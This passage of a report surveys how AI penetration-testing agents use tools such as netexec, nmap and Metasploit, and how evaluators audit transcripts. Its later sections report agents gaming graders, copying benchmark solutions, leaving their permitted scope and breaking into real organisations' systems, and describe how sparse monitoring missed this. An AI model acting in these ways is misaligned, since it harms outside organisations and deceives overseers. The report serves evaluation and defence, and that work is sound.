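The label for scans is also debatable. Happe and Cito classified the 11 scanning tasks as Active Scanning, although the agent's machine was already inside the network. Moving them to Discovery would raise that tactic's share of the labels from 42% to 47%.

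### Invalid commands

On average, 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid. The rate ranged from 27.5% to 45.7% across runs. Happe, a professional penetration tester, sorted the errors into two types.

In a Type 1 error, the tool detects a mistake, such as a missing mandatory option or an option the model invented, and stops with an error message. In a Type 2 error, the tool accepts input that can't work, such as the name of a folder that doesn't exist or a placeholder like "enter hash here" passed to a password cracker. Happe counted only obvious cases as Type 2, so the true share of faulty commands may be higher. A valid command can still fail, as when a correctly written login attempt uses the wrong password.

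Type 1 errors are easier for the agent to repair because the error message usually identifies the problem. For example, GPT-4o often called ldapsearch, a directory client, with a wrong option that happened to print the help page, so the model could correct its next command. Type 2 errors often look like network faults because many security tools report a failed connection when the username or password is wrong. The model may then look for a problem with the network.

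Netexec had the most invalid calls, about 114 of its 244. That is nearly a third of all the invalid calls in the table, and 97 of the 114 were Type 1. Netexec's options have to be given in a complicated order, and the model made these mistakes even though the instructions described the basic syntax. When only valid calls are counted, smbclient moves into first place with 187, and netexec has 130.

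Hashcat had the highest error rate. Of its 34 calls, 32 failed, all with Type 2 errors. Hashcat reads captured hashes from a text file. If a line doesn't exactly match the format of the selected hash type, hashcat prints a warning and skips it. The agent often supplied hashes in the wrong format, or text that wasn't a hash.

Some of these failures began with the planner. Happe and Cito describe a case in which the planner's instruction to crack a particular user's password did not include the hash. The executor had no memory of earlier tasks, so in such cases it usually searched the Kali machine for a saved copy or tried to capture the hash again from the network. One omission could add several calls to cat and ls, another Kerberos request and a failed call to hashcat. The same models would produce different counts in a harness that kept the hash in a shared store.

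The agent often switched to John the Ripper when hashcat failed. Most of John's calls also had errors, but 16 of 40 were valid, compared with two of hashcat's 34. When a program was missing, the agent usually installed it. These fixes worked often enough for the agent to compromise an account in every run. However, the executor had to relearn a tool's syntax with each new task, so it repeated the same mistakes throughout a run.

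Because there were so many errors, an analyst has to follow the successful chain of commands in each run to learn which tools contributed to a compromise. The errors may help defenders, since failed commands can be a warning sign.

### Activity that never reached the target

Cat, echo, ls and the two password crackers ran on the Kali machine. Together they account for 270 of the 1,010 calls, or 27%. None of those 270 calls sent anything to the target.

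Many of the invalid calls probably didn't reach the target either, because a tool that rejects its options usually stops before it contacts another machine. Netexec, smbclient, nmap, GetNPUsers and smbexec had about 148 Type 1 errors between them. If all of these calls ended before any traffic left the Kali machine, fewer than 600 of the 1,010 calls reached the target.

Those calls produced very unequal amounts of traffic. A computer has 65,535 numbered ports for ordinary connections, so a full scan of GOAD's five servers covers 327,675 ports. One nmap call can therefore generate far more connection attempts than all 231 smbclient calls, and nmap could easily rank first if network events were counted instead of calls.

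A defender would miss part of the agent's search for passwords in shared folders. The agent downloaded files from folders open to guests and read them on the Kali machine. One file was a script containing a user's login details, which the agent found every time it analysed the script. The file server could have recorded the download, but not the agent recognising the password. The next sign at the target would be a login with the correct password. Another file contained a message between two users that hinted at a password. The agent recognised the two names but didn't match them to accounts or try the hinted word.

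The agent's preparation for password guessing was also invisible to the target. The agent wrote short lists of likely passwords, including some that matched the usernames' *Game of Thrones* theme, but the target would have received only the guesses the agent tried. Happe and Cito searched the logs for signs that the models had memorized GOAD's passwords in training and found none.

### What the counts can support

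The instructions influenced which tools the agent chose. They told it to use netexec in place of an older program, and they named nmap, hashcat, John the Ripper and the Impacket suite. Together, these tools account for 538 of the 1,010 calls, or 53%. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody ran the same test without the recommendations. Smbclient and rpcclient are better evidence of which tools the models choose without a recommendation, because the instructions mentioned neither. Smbclient was still the second most used tool, with 231 calls.

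The instructions also affected the tool counts by banning large vulnerability scanners, programs with a graphical interface, and commands that wait for input. They prohibited trying a large ready-made password list against live logins, though the agent could try short lists of its own. Without that rule, it might have made many more login attempts.

The agent worked around some of these limits. BloodHound maps the relationships between accounts in a Windows network, and testers normally explore its results in a graphical program. The agent couldn't open one, so it installed jq, a command-line tool for reading structured data, and searched the results with that. If the agent had had a graphical interface, jq might not have appeared in the logs. The agent also had only a Linux machine, and many Active Directory tools run best on Windows.

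GOAD's design also affects the counts. Happe and Cito later compared it to the poorly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company. It has weak Kerberos settings and shared folders open to guests, which favor the tools at the top of the table. A company without these weaknesses would probably see fewer successful file downloads, and perhaps more scanning. Nobody was defending the network, so the agent had little reason to limit noisy activity, apart from the risk of account lockouts.

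The study also had no human tester attack the same network under the same rules, although Happe and Cito judge that the agent worked much like a human penetration tester. The counts therefore can't show whether frequent use of netexec, or a 35.9% error rate, is typical of agents in particular.

When this pair of models attacked a weak Windows network from a Linux machine, with these instructions, most of its calls went to Windows clients, and it scanned the network in every run. The exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for other agents. The version of GPT-4o that wrote the commands dates from August 2024, and the version of o1 dates from December 2024.

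### Other models and the 2026 runs

Happe and Cito later extended the study to five model configurations, with six runs each: the original pair of o1 and GPT-4o, GPT-4o alone, DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. Their replication report contains no tool counts by model. An unofficial online summary of the journal version attributes the 72 tools and the 35.9% error rate to the o1 and GPT-4o pair, which matches the earlier version of the paper.

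Counts for the other models would probably differ. The abstract of the journal version by Happe and Cito mentions web application audits and social engineering (attempts to deceive people into helping an attacker). The replication report also describes a phishing attempt that failed because the network had no outgoing mail server and no real users. Such work needs different programs from the 15 tools in the 2025 table, which include no web client. A researcher could count the tools for each model from the public logs.

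In 2026, Happe and Cito tested the Cochise harness on GOAD with two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In five runs, each model took over at least one of the three domains every time and all three domains three times.

| Models | Runs | Accounts per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-4o (2025) | 6 | about 1 | $11.58 | $17.47 |
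| Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | 5 | 15.8 | $1.75 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 5 | 37.8 | $21.35 | $0.74 |

The 2025 rate comes from 11 account compromises in about 11.6 hours, counting an account once for each run that compromised it. The difference from 2026 is large, but accounts per hour exaggerates it because an attacker who controls a domain controller can extract the credentials of all the domain's users at once. The results also varied widely, with a deviation of about 20 accounts per hour for Claude Opus 4.7. Both the models and the harness had changed since 2025. The 2026 harness stores findings and compromised accounts in a separate component that the planner can query, which may prevent some of the information loss that caused errors in 2025.

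A project post on the website of netidee, an Austrian funder of internet projects, reports a more modest result for Gemini 3 Flash. In spring 2026, a recent version of Cochise using this model reliably took over one or two of the three domains for less than two euros.

Happe and Cito did not publish tool counts for the 2026 runs, although a researcher could produce them from the logs. The counts could differ considerably from those of 2025, because runs that reach full control of a domain include later stages of an attack that the 2025 runs rarely reached. In one published screenshot, the agent uses certipy-ad, a tool for Active Directory's certificate service, to gain administrator access to a domain controller. Certipy-ad is on the 2025 list of 72 tools but was not among the 15 most frequent.

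## How the target, the tools offered and the model change what agents use

In Happe and Cito's runs on GOAD, most calls went to clients for Windows services. Against a single website, most of those clients would have nothing to connect to. The model and the harness also affect which tools agents use. Two agents that attack the same website with the same model can still leave different tool names in their traces if their harnesses differ.

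### Web applications

Peng and colleagues counted the tool calls that 13 open-source harnesses and two general coding agents made on 22 challenges from XBOW, a set of deliberately flawed websites in which the agent has to find a hidden string. In the main comparison, every harness used the same model, DeepSeek-v3.2. They then ran two of the harnesses, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp, with four other models.

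Peng and colleagues claim that plain web requests are often the most common way agents interact with a target. They give no count for this, but their experiments can be used to test it. The table shows the share of tool calls that went to CTFSOLVER's request tool and, in XBow-Comp, to curl.

| Model | Request tool in CTFSOLVER | curl in XBow-Comp |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 79% | about 60% |
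| DeepSeek-v3.2 with reasoning | 66% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 45% |

Web requests were the most common type of call in seven of these eight combinations. In the eighth, curl was one percentage point behind the built-in tools of Kimi CLI, the coding agent that XBow-Comp runs on. The true shares of web requests may be higher, because Python scripts and shell commands can also send them. The fifth model, GPT-5.2, made 32% of its calls in XBow-Comp to Python, the highest share of any combination.

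The claim therefore holds for these websites, but the figures cover only solved challenges, and agents may behave differently in runs that fail. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the paper's text and tables sometimes differ (XBow-Comp's score with DeepSeek-v3.2 is 75 in one and 77 in the other). The claim also doesn't extend to Windows networks such as GOAD.

Several features of a website explain the pattern. The agent starts with the address, so it has little need to scan for machines. It learns mostly from the replies to its requests, and it can test an idea by resending a request with one field changed. The flaw is often in the site's own code, which no ready-made exploit covers. Peng and colleagues add that requests are useful from the first look at a site to the final check of a flaw, while a port scanner helps mainly at the start.

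Harder websites increased the number of tool calls more than they changed the mix of tools. One harness, SickHackShark, averaged 155 calls per solved Easy challenge, 233 per Medium and 506 per Hard. Curl, Python and the harness's to-do list each made up roughly 18% to 27% of calls at every level. More calls did not mean better results. The harness with the longest Hard runs averaged 801 calls per solved challenge but scored far below CTFSOLVER.

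Some tool calls, such as those to SickHackShark's to-do list, start no utility and send nothing to the target. In CTFSOLVER, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 23% of its calls to a tool that summarises findings. Leaving those calls out raises the share of web requests from 46% to about 60% (46 ÷ 77). In LuaN1ao, another harness, 11% to 20% of calls were to a tool for writing down hypotheses.

A harness's rules can also shorten a trace. XBow-Comp ends a run when the model completes a round without a tool call. GPT-5.2 sometimes did this after about 20 of the 100 permitted rounds, so its low totals partly reflect the stopping rule. Only Claude Opus 4.6 used XBow-Comp's option to hand a subtask to a second agent, and command counts for those runs have to include both agents.

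Some web tests can't show which tools agents prefer. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 346 tasks in 12 web scenarios. It used a fixed procedure to collect information about each target with programs such as nmap and curl, and did not score this step. A log of the test would therefore include these programs whether or not the model would have chosen them.

### Single vulnerable machines

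*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable applications. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4.5. It could use any tool in a standard Kali installation and received only a description of the task. The researchers measured its progress through eleven milestones, from listing open ports to obtaining credentials.

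Claude Code often probed applications with its own curl commands and scripts instead of Nuclei, a vulnerability scanner with thousands of ready-made checks. Wang and colleagues observed this but give no counts. They suspect that such specialised tools appear less often in the models' training data, but they did not test this.

The agent also varied its port scans between sessions, covering every port in one, the 1,000 most common in another, and its own list in a third. Scans that each count as one tool use could therefore produce very different amounts of traffic.

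The tool mix can look very different when the target has a well-known flaw and the agent has Metasploit. In *PentestMCP*, Ezetta and Feng (2025) gave an agent MCP servers for nmap, Nuclei and Metasploit. The first target had the Apache Struts flaw that attackers used to breach the credit agency Equifax in 2017. In the published run, Claude Opus 4 made 11 tool calls: one to nmap, one to Nuclei and nine to Metasploit.

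The second target had the Windows file-sharing flaw used by the WannaCry ransomware. Of the 13 calls that Ezetta and Feng print from GPT-5's run, 11 went to Metasploit and two to nmap. The two example runs show that Metasploit can dominate a trace, although it was not among the 15 most frequent tools in the GOAD runs. Two runs are too few to estimate how often agents use it.

Ezetta and Feng also tried four other models on both targets and added a curl server to the tools. They published each model's total calls, which ranged from 3 to 13, but didn't break them down by utility. OpenAI's o3 broke into the Struts server in four calls. It wrote its own exploit and sent it with curl instead of using the Metasploit server. The choice of model therefore changed which utility was used, even though the target and the tools suited Metasploit.

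Other studies name tools without counting calls to them. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) used practice machines from Hack The Box and Metasploitable, with tasks that included nmap scans and login attempts with Hydra, a password-guessing program. The paper reports the number of exchanges with the user and human interventions. For example, GPT-4 needed 24 exchanges and four interventions for the reconnaissance tasks. One exchange can lead to several commands or none, so these figures don't show how often an agent used nmap.

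### Networks of several machines, and human testers

Deng and colleagues ran the same five harnesses on XBOW's websites and on GOAD. An XBOW task typically takes one to three steps, and better tools resolved 68% of the failures. A successful attack on GOAD takes five to ten steps across several machines, and 79% of the failures remained with better tools. In many of these remaining failures, the agent already had adequate tools but lost track of earlier findings or committed too early to one line of attack.

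A ranking of tools or harnesses from a Windows network may not hold on a website. With GPT-4o, Cochise was the only one of the five harnesses to compromise a machine on GOAD, a Windows network. Deng and colleagues attribute this to its focus on Active Directory. On XBOW's web tasks, Cochise completed 34%, while the more general VulnBot completed 39%.

Researchers need human testers on the same network to find out which habits are particular to agents. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) covers the methods and results of both groups on a live enterprise network. The agent harness, ARTEMIS, compared favourably with the professionals at a fraction of their cost.

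The test conditions limit what the comparison shows about tool habits. The groups were too small for reliable statistical tests. Participants had up to ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and the shorter time may have discouraged slow methods such as long password-cracking jobs. The organisation's IT staff also knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped. On a network where staff blocked such actions, both people and agents would have had to find other tools, so the mix of tools could differ.

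### Shell, wrappers and MCP servers

The harness determines the tool names that appear in a trace. Peng and colleagues ran Claude Code and Kimi CLI on the same websites, with the same model and short instructions. Claude Code made most of its calls to "kali_terminal", while Kimi CLI's most frequent tool on the Easy and Medium challenges was curl, with 46% and 54% of its calls. Claude Code could also run curl through the terminal, so a ranking by tool name could hide its web requests. An analyst has to read the commands inside the terminal calls before comparing the two.

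With a plain shell, a missing program can end the run. In one VulnBot run, an installation failed and the harness tried to run the program anyway. The system displayed a prompt offering to install it, which the harness had no way to answer, and the process hung. A count of requested commands would include this program even though it never started.

Wrappers can change which tool an agent uses for the same task. The wrapper Tinyctfer also runs on Claude Code but requires the model to check flaws through a Python tool. On one challenge, plain Claude Code could test an idea with one curl command and read the reply, while Tinyctfer had to write a script, run it and read the result. A web request therefore appeared in Tinyctfer's trace as Python.

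The Python route also left less evidence. After one failed attempt, Tinyctfer recorded only that the website had blocked it. The plain agent kept the website's full reply, which explained what the site had rejected. An investigator couldn't learn that from Tinyctfer's trace.

Some wrappers start more than one utility. Deng and colleagues' PentestGPT v2 also has "skills", which combine several tools into a larger operation and can automatically try another tool if the preferred one fails. One call by the model may therefore start several programs. If the log contains only the skill's name, the analyst can't tell which programs ran or which worked.

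Splitting a program into several tools can raise the number of calls an agent makes to it. PentestMCP offers ten tools through four MCP servers. Nmap, curl and Nuclei have one tool each, and Metasploit has seven, with separate tools for searching its catalogue, reading about an attack, choosing options, launching the attack and managing the resulting connection. A person could do all of this after starting Metasploit's console once. Claude Opus 4's nine calls to Metasploit therefore partly reflect how Ezetta and Feng divided the program.

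Mistakes also increase the number of tool calls. When GPT-5 first tried to launch the attack, it left out a required field and the server returned an error. The agent then looked up the same information again before retrying. The omission added two calls to Metasploit's total.

The same design hides some of what the agent does. The last three calls in the Struts run have the same tool name, but each sent a different command to the target. Two read files and one checked which account the agent was using. The three calls would look alike in a record that leaves out arguments, as OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend by default.

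A process log of the Struts run might show nmap and Nuclei starting but hardly any sign of Metasploit activity. The Metasploit server passes requests to a Metasploit service that is already running, so most of the nine calls need not start a new program on the agent's machine.

### The cost of offering a tool

An agent may also never use a tool because its operators decided not to offer it. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, propose an Integration Friction Index, which estimates how hard it is to include a tool in a system that runs without supervision. They rate each tool from 0 to 4 on four kinds of cost: the engineering work to let an agent call it (E), the effort to obtain credentials or approvals (O), the legal permission it requires (L), and the maintenance it needs (M). The index is a weighted sum:

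IFI = w₁E + w₂O + w₃L + w₄M, where the weights add up to 1.

With equal weights, the index is the average of the four ratings. These are five of the ten tools they rated:

| Tool | Use | E | O | L | M | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Checks source code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Playwright | Controls a web browser | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| sqlmap | Tests websites for database flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
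| ZAP | Scans running web applications | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.75 |
| nmap | Scans networks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |

Nmap has the worst score of the five, although it is easy to call. Scanning a network without permission can be illegal, and customers don't always own all the infrastructure they ask someone to test. Noumi and colleagues therefore leave nmap out of their platform's default setup and require a signed document before anyone turns it on. Nmap's absence from that platform's logs would reflect this legal precaution rather than the model's preferences.

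ZAP relies on a person to log in to the website through a graphical interface. If one of its login settings is wrong, it can scan the site while logged out and miss everything behind the login page. Noumi and colleagues suggest logging in first with a browser tool such as Playwright, then passing the list of pages to the scanner. The trace would then include browser activity that a scanner-only test wouldn't produce.

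The ranking depends on the weights. If the index counted only engineering cost, nmap would score 1 and ZAP 4, which reverses their order. The researchers rated the tools using their own judgement from integrating them. The index can help explain why a system offers certain tools, but it doesn't measure how often agents call them.

### The same model with and without a special toolkit

The evidence on special toolkits is mixed. Deng and colleagues found that their layer of wrappers and tool documentation alone raised completion on XBOW from 54% to 68%. In an earlier test, they added missing documentation and usage instructions to PentestGPT, an older harness, and its completion rate rose from 27% to 38%.

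Peng and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they varied the number of tools in a harness called CyberStrike. It scored 55 points with 30 tools and 58 with 115, a difference they think is more likely due to chance. Deng's team helped the model use its tools correctly, whereas Peng's team mostly gave it more tools, which help only if the agent picks them at the right moment.

The larger toolkit still changed which tools CyberStrike used. With 30 tools, specialised security tools made up between 7% and 8% of calls on Easy and Medium challenges. With 115 tools, their share rose from 19.6% on Easy challenges to 33.5% on Medium and 40.6% on Hard. The Hard figure may reflect very little data, because this version solved only one Hard challenge.

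Agents can leave even a suitable tool unused. On one challenge, the version with 115 tools had a program made for exactly the website's type of flaw but never called it. It spent most of its rounds on general tools and failed, while the version with 30 tools solved the challenge. LuaN1ao's tool for looking up security knowledge appeared in only 22 of 44 logs and made up at most 1.8% of the calls in any log.

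General coding agents did well without specialised tools. With DeepSeek-v3.2, Claude Code scored 69 and Kimi CLI 72, higher than most of the purpose-built harnesses. XBow-Comp, which adds specialised instructions and a knowledge base to Kimi CLI, scored 77. Tinyctfer scored lower than plain Claude Code. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to Tinyctfer's compulsory Python tool. Both coding agents still did poorly on the Hard challenges.

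Wang and colleagues got better results than plain Claude Code by adding a planner and a set of predefined actions. Their system, CheckMate, tracks what the agent has found and offers it matching actions, including Metasploit modules and Nuclei checks. It obtained a command shell on the target in 88% of its attempts. Its success rate was more than 20% above Claude Code's, at less than half the cost and time.

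CheckMate changed both the planning and the tools, so this result doesn't show how much the tools contributed. CheckMate's design would also change the tool counts, because its planner lists the available Nuclei checks for an application it has identified, while plain Claude Code might write a curl command instead.

An agent's performance also depends on the pairing of model and harness. When Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in a different coding agent, or ran Claude Code with OpenAI's o4-mini, neither combination pinpointed an exploitable flaw on any target. A tool count from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone.

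### Scripts that agents write themselves

Agents write their own code in several situations, including when they lack a suitable tool. When CyberStrike had only 30 tools, Python's share of its calls rose from 11.2% on Easy challenges to 29.3% on Medium ones. Peng and colleagues interpret this as the agent replacing missing tools with its own code. The method had limits, since the 30-tool version solved none of the Hard challenges.

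A script is also practical when a test needs logic that a single command can't easily express, such as logging in, keeping the session open and using a value from one page in a request to the next. In other cases the harness requires Python, as Tinyctfer does, or the model writes its own code even though a dedicated tool is available, as o3 did on the Struts server.

How often a model uses Python depends on the other tools it has. GPT-5.2 made 32% of its calls to Python in XBow-Comp but only 3% in CTFSOLVER, which Peng and colleagues describe as having functionally richer tools. It scored 74 in CTFSOLVER and 55 in XBow-Comp, but the two harnesses differ in other ways, so the higher score doesn't prove that Python held the model back.

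Scripts also make tool statistics less certain, because a Python script may or may not send web requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in XBow-Comp, curl accounts for 45% of calls, and curl and Python together account for 60%. The share of calls that send web requests is therefore between 45% and 60%, depending on how many of the Python scripts contact the website, and this leaves out other tools that might send requests. An analyst can narrow the range only by reading the scripts or matching them to network records.

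The same problem affects comparisons over time. If an agent switches from nmap to a Python script that tries the same ports, its nmap count falls to zero. A defender who watches only for program names would see less reconnaissance, although the target still receives the connection attempts. The script might also scan differently from nmap, so its traffic could need a separate check.

None of these studies measures whether newer models write more scripts. Peng and colleagues compared five models released within a few months of each other, which can show differences between models but not a trend. Their results were also mixed. GPT-5.2 used Python for a high share of its calls in one harness and a low share in the other, while Claude Opus 4.6 mostly used request tools in both. The GOAD runs used older models, o1 and GPT-4o, but also had a different target and instructions.

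As models improve, agents could use their own scripts more, or dedicated tools more. Developers compete to improve their models' coding, so scripts should become easier for agents to write and more likely to work. But better models may also make fewer mistakes with dedicated tools. For example, a model that handles netexec's complicated options correctly has less reason to write a replacement.

To measure the trend, researchers would need to run successive versions of a model in the same harness, with the same targets, tools and instructions. They would also need to save every script and record what it did on the network. A rise in Python calls could mean that agents are replacing nmap and curl with Python, or using it for work that never reaches the target, such as reading downloaded files.

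## Reviewing test transcripts for out-of-scope actions and invalid results

Tool counts and scores mean little if the agent left the permitted network or got its answer without solving the task. Evaluators check for both problems by reviewing the transcripts after the runs. In 2026, one review found break-ins at real organisations that had gone unnoticed for months.

### How to audit a finished run

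Auditors need a written scope to compare the run with. The scope should list the machines the agent may attack, the machines it must leave alone, and the outside services it may use for support. Agents commonly use such services. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents in its tests used the internet mostly to install software and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now permits package installation and access to a list of approved domains in its cyber tests.

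The reviewer then lists every destination in the run and checks each one against the scope. Scripts can keep destinations out of the command text, so the reviewer should also use network records where they exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test whose fictional target company had the same name as a real website. A reviewer who checked only the name would have accepted the real site as the target. The instructions to the model also wrongly stated that it had no internet access, so a reviewer shouldn't skip a run because its documentation describes it as offline.

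Next, the reviewer traces each success backwards. They find the output in which the submitted flag (the hidden string in a capture-the-flag exercise) or the working password first appeared, then the command that produced that output. They repeat this until they reach information the agent had at the start. In a valid run, the chain passes through the weakness the task was meant to test, while in an invalid run it may end at a published solution or a file the testers left behind by mistake. CAISI once found that agents had obtained a flag from a configuration file they could open.

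The reviewer should also count the answers that the agent submitted. This check matters most where the harness accepts unlimited submissions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a check for agents that list all possible answers one after another, and treats transcripts as a way to find such attempts and to judge whether the task can withstand them.

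The reviewer then needs to confirm the agent's claim of success on the target. They can check whether the account works, the file exists, or the server logged the login. They have to do this before the testers reset the machines, unless the testers kept a copy. If the target belongs to a real company, the reviewer should ask the company to check its records and shouldn't try the access again.

Finally, the reviewer marks each finding as confirmed, contradicted or unresolved, and cites the number of the message it is based on. Findings about what the model believed are usually unresolved. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because the models thought those systems were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what the model wrote. A safer entry would be "the model wrote that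 the system was simulated".

Failed runs also need an audit. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions. They read the transcripts and found that the agent had sometimes refused key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* also reports refusals and faults in tool use. Counting such runs as ordinary failures may understate what the model can do.

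### Memorised answers

Guides to breaking into GOAD are public, so a model could have learned GOAD's passwords in training. Happe and Cito searched their logs for signs of this, which they call non-causal attack flows, and found no steps that were unexplained by anything earlier in the run. An example would be an agent logging in with a correct password it had never found, guessed or cracked.

A reviewer who repeats this check needs to know what information the agent was given at the start. The GOAD agent began with a list of possible usernames, so a correct username with no earlier lookup was not suspicious. Passwords are harder to judge, because a correct one from the agent's own *Game of Thrones* lists could come from memory or from a sensible guess. The number of attempts would help separate these, since an unusual password that is right the first time is harder to explain as a guess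 than the fortieth entry on a list.

The search can find memorised answers only when the agent used them as a shortcut. A model that remembered which server was weak could still scan the network before attacking that server, and every step would have a plausible cause. Evaluators could test for this by changing the passwords and moving the weaknesses, then comparing the results with those on the public version.

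### Cheating on cyber benchmarks

In late 2025, CAISI published a review of its older test logs. It had built a tool that used language models to read the transcripts and flag possible cheating, and people checked every successful case that CAISI reported. The review distinguishes solution contamination, where the agent gets information it should not have had, from grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

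On Cybench, the tool found that GPT-5 had taken three solutions from online write-ups and o3 had taken one. On CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit one specified software flaw, and the scoring program checks the target for the intended effect. Five models, including Opus 4 and GPT-4o, produced that effect on some of the 15 tasks without using the specified flaw. Because the effect was real, only the backwards trace could show that these results were invalid.

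CAISI ran the models a varying number of times, so these counts can't be turned into reliable rates. Rates can be calculated for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because each model tried each of the 498 tasks once. The tool found that o4-mini had passed five tasks (1.0%) with changes that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the fault, and that o3 had solved two (0.4%) by reading a newer version of the code. CAISI warns that the tool may have missed cases.

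Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one CAISI comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and none of the guesses worked. Evaluators can correct scores by counting only the successful cheats, but they also need to count the attempts to learn how agents treat rules.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks tried to get around the rules, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That figure is higher than CAISI's, but it isn't comparable because it covers shortcuts and workarounds as well as prohibited actions, while CAISI counted successful cheating.

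Some of the behaviour CAISI found came from unclear rules. Its Cybench instructions did not tell the models that they couldn't look up flags online. Its CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up any additional information, although CAISI considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. After CAISI rewrote the rules, its review tool raised fewer false alarms.

### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found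 no evidence of real-world harm.

The first warning came on the morning of 28 July 2026, when network monitoring in UK AISI's general security system flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the attempt on the open-source project, and stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. Staff then checked all the runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found the rest of the 19 actions.

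The activity had begun on 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone noticed. UK AISI says real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the activity sooner, and is now introducing it. UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the same day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in their combined 44 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so the total does not represent 19 separate decisions to break the rules.

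Two faults make scores from this test harder to interpret. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope, so its failure is weak evidence that it lacked the ability. One agent also left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and a reviewer tracing a later agent's result may also need to read the transcript of an earlier run.

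### The chance of missing every affected run

Suppose that no alert had gone off and a reviewer had picked 10 of the 122 runs at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The reviewer misses all 10 affected runs only if the whole sample comes from the 112 others, and the probability of that is:

C(112,10) / C(122,10) = (112/122) × (111/121) × … × (103/113) ≈ 0.41

The reviewer would have had a 41% chance of finding nothing. The calculation assumes that every run is equally likely to be picked, that no run is picked twice, and that UK AISI's count of 10 is complete. It also assumes that the reviewer reads each run in full and always recognises an unsanctioned action. If the reviewer recognised only four affected runs in five, that chance would rise to about 50%.

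| Runs read, chosen at random | Chance of missing every affected run |
|---|---|
| 10 of all 122 | 41% |
| 20 of all 122 | 15% |
| 31 of all 122 | 5% |
| 10 of the 43 with Mythos 5 | 7% |

The last row relies on hindsight, because before the incident a reviewer could have chosen those 43 runs only by guessing which model was most likely to cause trouble.

Finding one affected run is also easier than finding the worst one. A sample of 10 of the 122 runs has an 8% chance of including the worst. Checking 31 runs may be enough to learn whether something went wrong, but an evaluator who has to notify everyone affected must check all 122.

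Dubois and colleagues recommend targeted sampling of successful runs with suspiciously few steps, runs that came close to a limit, and runs in which the agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Such a sample should turn up more problems than a random one of the same size, but it can't show how common the problems are. An evaluator who also wants a rate needs to spend some of the reading time on a random sample.

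### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing stored transcripts. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cyber evaluations on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations that day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

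The search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access and found six affected runs, four of which involved the same organisation. The earliest incident was in April, so the evidence had been stored for about three months. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the break-ins.

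Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the test environment, knew that the machines were connected to the internet, though the transcripts contained strong hints. In all four runs against the same organisation, the model, Opus 4.7, eventually wrote that the system was real. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs, could have revealed the problem sooner.

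Only six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had a 96% chance of missing all of them. To have a 50% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have had to read about 15,400. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety reporting, notes that the incidents all occurred where Anthropic's monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity. If the monitoring had picked whole runs at random at that rate, it would have had about a 1.2% chance of including any of the six.

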